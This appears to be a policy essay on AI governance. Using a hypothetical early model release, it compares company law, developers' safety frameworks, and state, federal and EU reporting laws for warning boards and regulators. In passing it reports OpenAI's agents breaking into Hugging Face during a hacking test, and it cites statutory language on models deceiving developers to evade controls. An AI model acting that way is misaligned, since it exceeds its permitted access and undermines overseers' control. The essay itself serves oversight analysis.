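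Directors have a quicker remedy than a lawsuit, because they can discipline or dismiss a chief executive who hides things from them. They don't need to prove bad faith in court or wait for someone to suffer harm. This power is a much stronger argument for relying on company law than lawsuits are, but it depends on the directors finding out and being willing to act.

### What the safety frameworks add

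A developer's own rules could fill some of these gaps by specifying who decides on a release and what the board hears beforehand. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which also rated developers' safety practices in 2024.

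They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the framework did not mention to 100% for one it met in an exemplary way. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher did the initial scoring of the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

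Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. A developer that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. So better rules already existed in the industry, but most developers hadn't adopted them.

Developers scored especially poorly on having an executive risk officer, a senior person whose main job is to oversee risk. Eight of the twelve scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and release decisions. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for partly similar roles. Even at Anthropic, the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make the decisions or to challenge them.

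NVIDIA scored highest on escalation procedures, at 75%, partly because it had committed to regular safety drills. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. The researchers mostly gave credit for emergency plans, such as pausing training or restricting access to a model after an incident, so a developer could score well without any rule that the chief executive must warn the directors before breaking a safety commitment.

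Another criterion, on reporting risks to senior management and the board, is closer to the two-step duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75% on it. Amazon scored 50% for requiring its testing team to tell named senior executives, though not the board, about any model that crosses a critical threshold. xAI scored 0%.

Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than behaviour, so a developer with good but unwritten practices could score badly. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came second on governance. Neither point makes much difference to the main finding, because anyone who wants to rely on a developer's rules needs them in writing.

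The table shows what the study found for five developers, based on the versions of their policies that it scored in 2025. Developers revise these policies, so the table is not a guide to the rules in force in late 2026. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026. A dash means that the study's main findings describe no specific arrangement.

| Developer | Who decides | What the board receives | Can the board reverse the decision? | Who outside the company is told |
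|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and the decision | — | A relevant authority, if a model needs more than the basic safeguards; the public, in summary |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, which can act without its internal safety advisers | Reports that the SSC asks for | Yes | The public, for major releases |
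| Google DeepMind | — | — | — | Government authorities, as an aim, if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety |
| Meta | A leadership team | — | — | — |
| xAI | Only vaguely described | No structured reports | — | The public, through evaluation results, although xAI released Grok 4 without a model card |

Directors can overrule an executive under general company law, so a board has this power even where the fourth column shows a dash. Putting the power in a framework lets everyone know in advance who can step in, and makes it hard for directors to say that releases are not their responsibility.

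If Larkfield had used Anthropic's 2025 rules, its directors would have received the release decision and a report on the model's safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have received the same material before the release. A careful reader might have noticed that the cyberattack results were missing. These rules come fairly close to the first step of the two-step duty, but they would not have required anyone to state that a promise was about to be broken. Under OpenAI's rules, the directors could have reversed the decision, but they might have had to know which report to ask for.

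Anthropic's 2025 policy also provided for an outside review of compliance about once a year. A review might find the early release and embarrass the company, but probably months after customers got the model.

The last column matters most for the second step, warning a regulator. Anthropic promised to tell an authority about an unusually capable model, and Google DeepMind aimed to do so, but those notices depend on what the model can do. Larkfield's model might never reach the relevant level, or might reach it without the company knowing, since nobody has finished the tests. None of the five arrangements would have had the company tell a regulator that its directors had voted to break a commitment.

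### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of September 2026 is the most recent attempt to make this approach work across the industry. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, so it covers all five developers in the table.

The signatories agreed to four layers of controls, the wording of which is reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It is also to ensure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.

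The fourth layer is an independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams that run them and from internal and external auditors. This could be a real change at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose frameworks scored 10% or less for having a board committee on risk. Directors would also no longer depend entirely on the chief executive for information. If Larkfield had signed, its committee might have heard about the missing cyberattack tests from the internal team or the outside evaluator.

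This direct access to the board has a precedent in the federal guidelines on sentencing organisations, which the Delaware Court of Chancery quotes in *McDonald's*. They recommend that the people who run a compliance programme have direct access to the board or one of its committees. A company with an effective programme can receive credit for it when sentenced for a crime, but the accord offers no comparable reward.

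It also sets no deadline for the reports to the committee. Larkfield's internal team could comply by sending its findings every quarter, and the directors would read about the 16 March release in April. The reports cover whether the controls are working as intended. A decision to skip a control for commercial reasons might count as a failure of that control, but the wording doesn't make this explicit.

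The arrangements for auditors are also loose. According to Kumari in *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one way of testing, and the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assurance services for AI, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because an auditor whose fees depend on the developer may hesitate to give the developer's board bad news.

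Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops. A government task force announced on 4 October is due to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. For now, the accord gives nobody a way to compel a report if a signatory's committee never receives one.

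### Keeping the warning inside the company

Speed is a good reason to leave the matter to the company. Larkfield's chief executive could phone the directors on 9 March, explain the competitor's plans and ask what they thought. They might agree that afternoon to run the cyberattack tests first. Under the two-step duty, the chief executive took until 11 March to send a proper letter and the directors voted the next day, which left four days before the model was due out on 16 March, rather than seven.

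Confidentiality is a stronger argument. A useful warning would identify the dangerous abilities nobody had tested, and that information could help an attacker if it leaked. It would also include a launch date, which would interest competitors and, at a listed company, could move the share price. Every additional reader adds some risk of a leak. Banking and nuclear regulators handle secrets, but a new AI agency would have to show that it could too.

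The argument from candour is that a chief executive would tell the board less if the warning could also reach a regulator. An executive writing only to the directors might admit that the cyberattack tests are worrying, or that the testing organisation is not fully trustworthy. If a regulator could receive the same letter a day later, lawyers would probably remove those sentences. The letter would then satisfy the duty but tell the directors less than a frank phone call. The two-step duty creates this problem even when the board later rejects the plan, because the chief executive has to write the warning before the directors vote.

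These arguments are reasonable, but the Delaware cases give them little support. Nothing in those cases suggests that executives kept quiet because a regulator might read their reports. Stockholders alleged that food-safety problems at Blue Bell and harassment at McDonald's were not reported to the directors as they should have been. The executives could have reported both in private, but being able to speak candidly helps only if an executive decides to speak.

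A company could also get most of the benefit of candour while keeping the second step, the warning to the regulator. The chief executive could discuss the plan freely with the directors, then send them a short formal warning containing only the promise, the planned breach and the date. If the board went ahead, only that warning and the board's reasons would have to go to the regulator. Lawyers would still shape the formal warning, but the directors would already have discussed the plan frankly.

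The more serious objection is that nobody outside the company learns of an override. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive does everything that company law requires, tells the directors the whole truth on 9 March and answers all their questions. They vote to release anyway. A court would be very reluctant to second-guess that informed decision. If the company follows the accord, an independent committee has a complete file. But the testers may still believe they have until 26 March, and the customers who get the model on 16 March don't know that the company has broken its promise to them.

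Company law mainly protects a company and its stockholders from the people who run it, so it works best when the directors and the chief executive disagree. Here they agree, and most of the people a cyberattack could harm own no shares in Larkfield. A supporter of company law could accept this and still oppose a personal duty on the chief executive. The board would remain responsible for the first step, and a law requiring the company to report could address the interests of people outside it.

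## The case for relying on company-wide reporting laws

A legislature can protect people outside the company without regulating what a chief executive tells the directors. It can require the company to publish its safety commitments, keep to them and report certain facts to a public authority, and fine the company if it doesn't. California has done this since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce similar rules since August 2026. Under laws like these, Larkfield's chief executive and directors can decide for themselves what to tell each other, as long as the outside testers finish before customers get the model.

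One advantage of company-wide reporting laws is that the state has less to prove. To fine Larkfield for breaking its safety framework, California's Attorney General would mainly need the published promise, the testing schedule and the release date. Punishing the chief executive for failing to warn the board would be harder, because a prosecutor would have to establish what the chief executive had decided by 9 March, whether the chief executive knew that the plan broke a promise, and whether a phone call to two directors counted as a warning. Much of the evidence would be private messages and people's memories. A chief executive could also resign or blame a colleague who was supposed to be in charge of testing, which a company can't do.

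Company-wide reporting laws would also keep officials out of a board's internal discussions. An authority that enforced a duty to warn the board and then a regulator would have to read warning letters and board minutes and decide whether the directors had understood the warnings. A law that binds only the company avoids this, and it gives executives no reason to be less candid with their directors.

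### What California requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States when it took effect.

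California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten subjects, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The subjects include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews test results before deciding to release a model. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the statute sets no minimum standard for most of them. If Larkfield had written that it consults outside testers "where appropriate", California would have had much less to enforce.

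A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. The company may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but it must describe the type of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

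A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. So if Larkfield announced on 16 March that it had followed its framework in full, that could be a second violation.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office.

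Incident reports go to the same office, but few events count as a "critical safety incident". If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a developer loses control of a model, the event counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

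Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about eleven minutes. It may be easier to win a case against a company than against its chief executive, but a fine this size would barely affect a company that large.

### New York's new office and Illinois's auditors

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely, but it requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail". Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has happened, so they can't delay the report by prolonging their own investigation.

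A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners and contact people before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. It has to renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement doesn't have to include planned release dates.

The office may also consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Without a new statute, it could perhaps use this power to require notice before a company departs from its framework. A developer might object that the law's examples, such as information about past incidents and copies of frameworks, are much less intrusive than a notice about a future release.

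The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules partly address the worry that auditors will hesitate to deliver bad news, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

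The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe in a report any material departure from the law's requirements, along with the company's reasons for it. The auditor must also assess in the report whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for the framework enough power to do their jobs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

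An auditor would probably find Larkfield's early release and record the commercial reason for it. That would give outsiders a reliable account of the breach, but it could arrive many months after customers got the model. The duties on frameworks and audits also begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their best models in all of them.

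### The European code and the Commission's powers

The European code of practice covers testing in more detail than the American laws do. As Kodama and Chen explain, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The evaluators should have adequate access, information and time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part of the code on safety and security.

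Signatories report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events. If an early release led to a serious incident, this analysis might uncover the decision to shorten testing.

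Meta declined to sign the code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and show how it does so. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, so a European fine could matter to it even though a Californian one would not.

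### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed assessors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Obernolte, would create a national version of these rules. It would require companies to publish frameworks, undergo yearly compliance audits and report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its definition of an incident is wider than California's because it includes a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

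The largest developers would also need a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. This would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. An auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while the assessor would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

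Assessors would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back or soften a bad report. They would also have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. In return, the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade cautious firms to become assessors, but it would also remove one reason for them to assess models carefully.

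The table compares the deadlines, recipients and penalties. All three state laws and the bill shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | When it applies | Incident report due | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
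|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
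| European code and AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. That ban would probably cover a state law requiring notice to a state regulator before a breach. States could still set conditions when they buy AI systems, so a state could perhaps use its purchasing contracts to require chief executives to warn their board and then a regulator.

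### Larkfield's release under SB 53 and the code

Suppose that Larkfield's release takes place in March 2027, when California's law and the European code both apply.

SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the chief executive's decision of 9 March, because a plan to break the framework is not an incident. It doesn't require the company to report the directors' vote on 12 March either.

The first deadline is the release on 16 March. By then, Larkfield must publish its transparency report on its website, including a summary of the outside evaluators' involvement. If Larkfield were candid, it would explain that the testers had eleven of their twenty business days and never started testing for cyberattack risks. But it might mention only that an independent organisation had tested the model for biological and chemical risks. That could be true, and a court might have to decide whether the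 omission was misleading. Either way, officials would learn about the breach no earlier than other readers of the website.

They might learn even later if the directors amended the framework on 12 March to allow a shorter testing period. Larkfield would then have until 11 April, 26 days after the release, to publish the change and its justification. The amendment might also leave California with no violation to fine.

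The quarterly summary wouldn't help much. It covers risks from Larkfield's own use of the model, and the company could satisfy the rule without mentioning its plans for customers.

Europe's AI Office would not necessarily know sooner. The code only recommends twenty business days. Its general standard is "adequate" time, and Larkfield would argue that eleven days were adequate for this model. Kodama and Chen describe nothing in the code that would require the company to announce beforehand that it was cutting the testing short. The AI Office might find out if it asked, or if an employee used its online whistleblower tool.

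From 9 March until the release on 16 March, neither regime clearly requires anyone to tell an authority that Larkfield intends to break its promise. The deadlines in SB 53 depend on releases, incidents, changes to the framework and a quarterly timetable, so a decision to break the framework doesn't start any of them. The second step of the two-step duty would fill this gap.

The FRONTIER Act would narrow the gap but not close it. If Larkfield were large enough to need an assessor, it might have told the government in an earlier report that outside testers always finish before a release. Once the assessor determined that this was no longer true, it would have seven days to file a supplementary report. Even if the assessor reached that conclusion on 10 March, the deadline would be 17 March, the day after the release. The assessor would also have to discover the plan first, since the bill only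 requires the company to provide information on request.

Supporters of company-wide laws can reply that the prospect of a penalty deters violations. A chief executive who expects a fine and an embarrassing public report may decide to wait until 26 March. The embarrassment could deter a company, especially one that sells to cautious customers such as banks. The fine is a weaker deterrent. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 billion in ten days. If releasing ten days early increased that revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $14 million, fourteen times the maximum Californian fine for one violation.

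### How authorities have obtained information so far

The investigations of 2026 started after something had gone wrong. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI said in August that it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

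California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. At the start of October, about eleven weeks after the attack, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sought more detail on the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, and said his office was committed to determining whether the company should be held legally accountable.

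An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Duball describes reports that the investigation was likely to escalate.

These cases show that authorities can get information out of a developer without a special duty on its chief executive. A subpoena may produce more than a warning letter, because investigators choose the questions and the company can't leave out an awkward subject. But investigators need a reason to ask. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken into its systems, but nobody outside Larkfield except the testers would notice that a test never took place.

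Outside reviewers also depend on what a company's staff can share with them. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly giving confidential information to independent evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact with the organisations reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules, which may be true. The dismissals might still make other employees more careful about what they tell an auditor, and Illinois's law relies on auditors getting complete information.

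### What an official could do with a warning

How much closing the gap helps depends on what the authority does on Friday 12 March, when an official opens the notice of the directors' vote with only one working day left before the release.

In California, the official couldn't order Larkfield to wait. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a fine after a violation, but not suspend a release. The Attorney General might try to persuade a court to intervene under another law, but that would be difficult by Monday evening. New York's law also relies on fines. An official in either state could tell Larkfield that the state was watching and would seek the maximum penalty, and some boards would reconsider after a call like that.

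The European Commission has stronger powers, but using them takes time. Before asking for a restriction, it would probably want documents from Larkfield and perhaps its own evaluation of the model. An early notice would at least let it start that work before the release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a warning could lead directly to an order suspending a release. The Secretary of Commerce could issue one for up to 45 days after making a preliminary determination that the release presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. Normally the Secretary would first have to give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. A final order could follow for 90 days at a time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up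 to ten years.

Larkfield's case probably wouldn't qualify. The Secretary would learn from the notice that nobody had tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, but missing results are weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment from a very large developer, but the demand alone wouldn't delay the release. A power to suspend a release whenever a company planned to skip a promised test would fit this case better, although it would come close to requiring the government's approval.

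Still, an emergency power and an early warning are more useful together. The Secretary can't suspend a dangerous release that nobody has told the government about, and an official who receives a warning but has no powers may only be able to call the company. So people who support the bill have a reason to want some form of advance notice, even if they would rather put the duty on the company than on its chief executive.

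#### Staff, secrecy and too many notices

The official would also need someone who could judge the risk. California sends its incident reports to an emergency agency, and SB 53 does not provide for hiring people who know how to test a model's hacking ability. New York's arrangement looks better suited because it has a dedicated office funded by developers. But the office does not start work until January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it will have enough experts or how quickly they can act.

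Confidentiality is easier to solve. AGORA's text of SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and protected reports from employees from California's public records law. New York exempts the first two from its own records law. A notice of a planned breach isn't on either list, so a legislature that adopted the two-step duty would need to add it. Otherwise a journalist or a competitor might be able to request it. California can also share incident reports with the federal government and other agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. A warning about possible cyberattacks would need a similar rule so that it could reach the agencies best able to use it.

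Executives might also send too many notices. If a chief executive could be fined for staying silent but not for sending an unnecessary notice, lawyers would advise reporting every late test and small change of plan. Officials might then start skimming the notices and miss an important one.

The two-step duty partly protects against this, because the regulator hears only after the directors have considered a warning and voted to go ahead. Most directors would rather not approve a long series of broken promises. The number of companies is also small. If the twelve developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored each sent one notice a month, the regulator would receive 144 a year, or fewer than three a week. A competent office could read that many notices but couldn't run a serious technical evaluation for each one, so the rule would need to let officials close trivial cases quickly.

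### Giving notice earlier, through the company

Supporters of company-wide laws could accept that the gap exists and close it with another duty on the company. SB 53 already requires a transparency report before or at the time of a release. A legislature could require large developers to send that report confidentially to the authority at least five working days before the release, and to list any part of the framework they did not intend to follow. For a release on 16 March, Larkfield's report would be due on 9 March, the day the chief executive made the decision. If the company couldn't finish the report that day, it would have to postpone the release.

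The FRONTIER Act contains a small precedent for confidential reports. A developer that released a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons could delay publishing the transparency report if it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release.

This amendment would give the authority more time than the two-step duty does, since officials wouldn't have to wait for the directors to vote. It would also reach a company whose directors never discuss releases. But every developer would have to file early for every release, including the many that keep all their promises. A narrower rule requiring companies to report only planned departures from their commitments would mean fewer filings, but it would depend on somebody admitting that a departure was planned.

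Neither version guarantees that the directors find out. A compliance manager could send Larkfield's report on 9 March, and the directors might first hear of the problem when an official calls about it. That may not matter to someone who cares only about the public, because the authority would know in time. But the directors are the only people in this example who can certainly stop the release by 16 March, and a law that doesn't require internal warnings may leave them uninformed.

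A company also can't report anything until someone inside it writes the report. New York requires each large developer to name a contact person for the office's questions, but that person doesn't have to volunteer anything. If Larkfield's chief executive told the compliance manager that the testing was "essentially complete", the company could file a report on time that disclosed no problems, and the manager might sincerely believe it.

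## The case for placing the duty on someone other than the chief executive

Some people would give the duty to warn to someone other than the chief executive, such as the head of safety. They argue that whoever wants to break a promise is the worst person to report it, because that person has a motive to write late, vaguely or not at all. Larkfield's head of safety knew about the early release on 9 March, objected to it, and probably stood to gain less from it than the chief executive did. The head of safety could have written to the directors that afternoon, with no motive to play down the missing cyberattack tests.

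The duty could instead fall on auditors, lawyers, risk officers, ordinary employees or outside evaluators who work inside the company. Whoever has it must learn of a plan to break a commitment in time to give warning, and be independent enough of the chief executive to describe the plan honestly. It must also be hard for the chief executive to fire them for doing so.

### Auditors and the one-day notice

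Congress gave auditors a duty much like this in 1995, when it added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The section covers accounting firms that audit listed companies, and Anthropic is now one of those companies. The notice goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether the act probably happened and how it could affect the accounts, for example through a fine. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must tell the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and make sure the board's audit committee knows. In most cases the company can then fix the problem without anyone telling the SEC.

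The auditor must report to the full board if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, the company doesn't fix it in time, and that inaction would justify an unfavourable audit report or the auditor's resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

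This resembles the two-step duty, with a useful addition. The company is responsible for telling the regulator, but its directors know that the auditor will if they don't.

Auditors have rarely made Section 10A reports. The General Accounting Office, which examined federal programmes for Congress, counted 29 between January 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year among thousands of listed companies. The count is old and hard to interpret. Companies may have corrected most problems as soon as an auditor raised them, which would be a success. Or auditors may have avoided conclusions that would have forced them to report a paying client. The frauds at Enron and WorldCom took place in the same period, so the second explanation is probably at least partly right.

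Section 10A would do little about Larkfield's release. California's fine for breaking the framework would be too small to be material to a very large developer's accounts. The auditor would also learn of the decision late, perhaps from board minutes, and few accountants could judge the importance of a missing cyberattack test. The safety auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 should understand the test, but they would probably learn of the decision just as late.

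Auditors do have good protection from an angry chief executive. A listed company's audit committee hires and dismisses the auditor. A company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the departing firm, which must state in a letter whether it accepts the company's account. Dismissing an auditor during a dispute would therefore draw attention to the dispute.

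### Lawyers and the limits of reporting upward

A lawyer may hear about a plan before anyone carries it out. At Larkfield, the chief executive might well ask the general counsel, the company's senior lawyer, how large a fine the early release could bring. After Enron, Congress told the SEC to write rules for lawyers in this position, and the SEC adopted them in 2003 as 17 CFR Part 205.

Part 205 covers lawyers who represent a listed company before the SEC, including those who advise on its filings. A lawyer who becomes aware of credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, or a material breach of an executive's or director's duties to the company, must report it to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into the report and, unless it proves unfounded, take reasonable steps to make the company respond.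 If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must report to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably thinks it would be futile to tell the executives can go straight to the directors.

The rule also covers violations that are about to happen, so it suits Larkfield better than Section 10A does. Delaware officers have a duty to keep the board informed, as the *McDonald's* litigation confirmed. A lawyer who learned that the chief executive meant to say nothing until 30 March might therefore have evidence of a coming breach of duty. But if the chief executive told the directors, the broken safety promise might not count as a violation under Part 205. The evidence must also be so clear that a prudent lawyer could not reasonably avoid the conclusion, which makes it easy for a nervous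 lawyer to justify staying silent.

In 2002 the SEC proposed a second step, in which an outside lawyer who reported a serious violation and got no proper response should resign and notify the SEC of having done so for professional reasons. Many lawyers opposed this "noisy withdrawal" because they thought clients would stop confiding in anyone who might have to alert the government. The SEC never adopted it. Instead, Part 205 permits a lawyer to disclose confidential information to the SEC in a few situations, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Even this was controversial, and in 2003 the Washington State Bar Association warned its members that the state's own confidentiality rules still applied.

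The lawyers' objection is convincing for an AI developer. If Larkfield's general counsel had to report planned breaches to a regulator, the chief executive might stop asking for legal advice about shortened tests and never learn that the plan was illegal. The permission in Part 205 would also do little for the public, because it protects investors' money and not, for example, a hospital that someone attacks with the model.

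In-house lawyers are also easy to remove. Part 205 lets a lawyer who is fired after reporting a violation tell the board that the report was the reason, but it creates no right to sue over the dismissal.

### A named safety officer

Safety officers are closer to the decision than auditors and don't depend on a client confiding in them, as lawyers do. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law. It would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. The framework would have to specify when the developer notifies federal authorities. The rules would apply to companies that train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

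Under Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a company would have to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" and, before deploying a model, confirm that it had implemented its own safety framework. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations.

Neither proposal requires this officer to warn the board or a regulator, or specifies who may dismiss them. A company could even name its chief executive to the role. But the confirmation in Anthropic's proposal would be a good place to attach a duty. If Larkfield's head of safety had to sign it before 16 March, the chief executive would have to either obtain a false signature or give a convincing explanation for why it was missing.

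Anthropic's proposal also includes a 30-day right to cure, which would give companies time to correct a violation. If Larkfield's testers finished on 26 March, ten days after the release, the company might avoid a penalty even though it had promised to complete the tests before releasing. A cure period makes sense for a missing document, but it would let a developer break a promise about timing with almost no consequence.

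Suppose a legislature gave the head of safety the duty to warn both the board and the regulator. The head of safety could send the letter to the directors on Tuesday 9 March. If the directors met by video the next day and voted to proceed, the head of safety would tell the regulator on Wednesday afternoon, leaving it three full working days before the release. The regulator had only one full working day when the chief executive wrote the letter. The directors would also get a letter from someone who disagreed with the plan, with the chief executive's reply attached if they wanted both sides.

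The weak point of giving the duty to the head of safety is independence, because that person usually depends on the chief executive for their job, bonus and next promotion. European banking law addresses this problem for banks' heads of risk by letting them take concerns directly to the part of the board that supervises management, and by barring the bank from removing them without that body's prior approval. An AI law could copy both rules and also require a public announcement when the head of safety changes, as happens when a company changes its auditor. But many developers would first have to create the job, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not provide for an executive risk officer.

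#### Internal auditors

An internal audit team, which checks whether a company's risk management works, is more independent than a safety officer because it reports to the board rather than the executives. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed such teams for AI developers in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). He thought they could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that they would slow the company down, that senior managers could capture them, and that the benefits would depend on the individual auditors' ability.

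The idea had support among specialists in 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 of them replied. On average they agreed with every practice, including having a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reported to the board. Agreement reached 98% for risk assessments before release and for outside audits of models. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered a small group and predates all the state laws on safety frameworks. It also can't show whether a risk officer would stand up to a chief executive.

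Internal auditors would be poorly suited to writing Larkfield's warning. They usually follow a plan the board approved months earlier, so they might not look at the testing until the summer. They would be better suited to receiving a warning, because the head of safety could call them on 9 March and they could go to the directors without asking the chief executive.

### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

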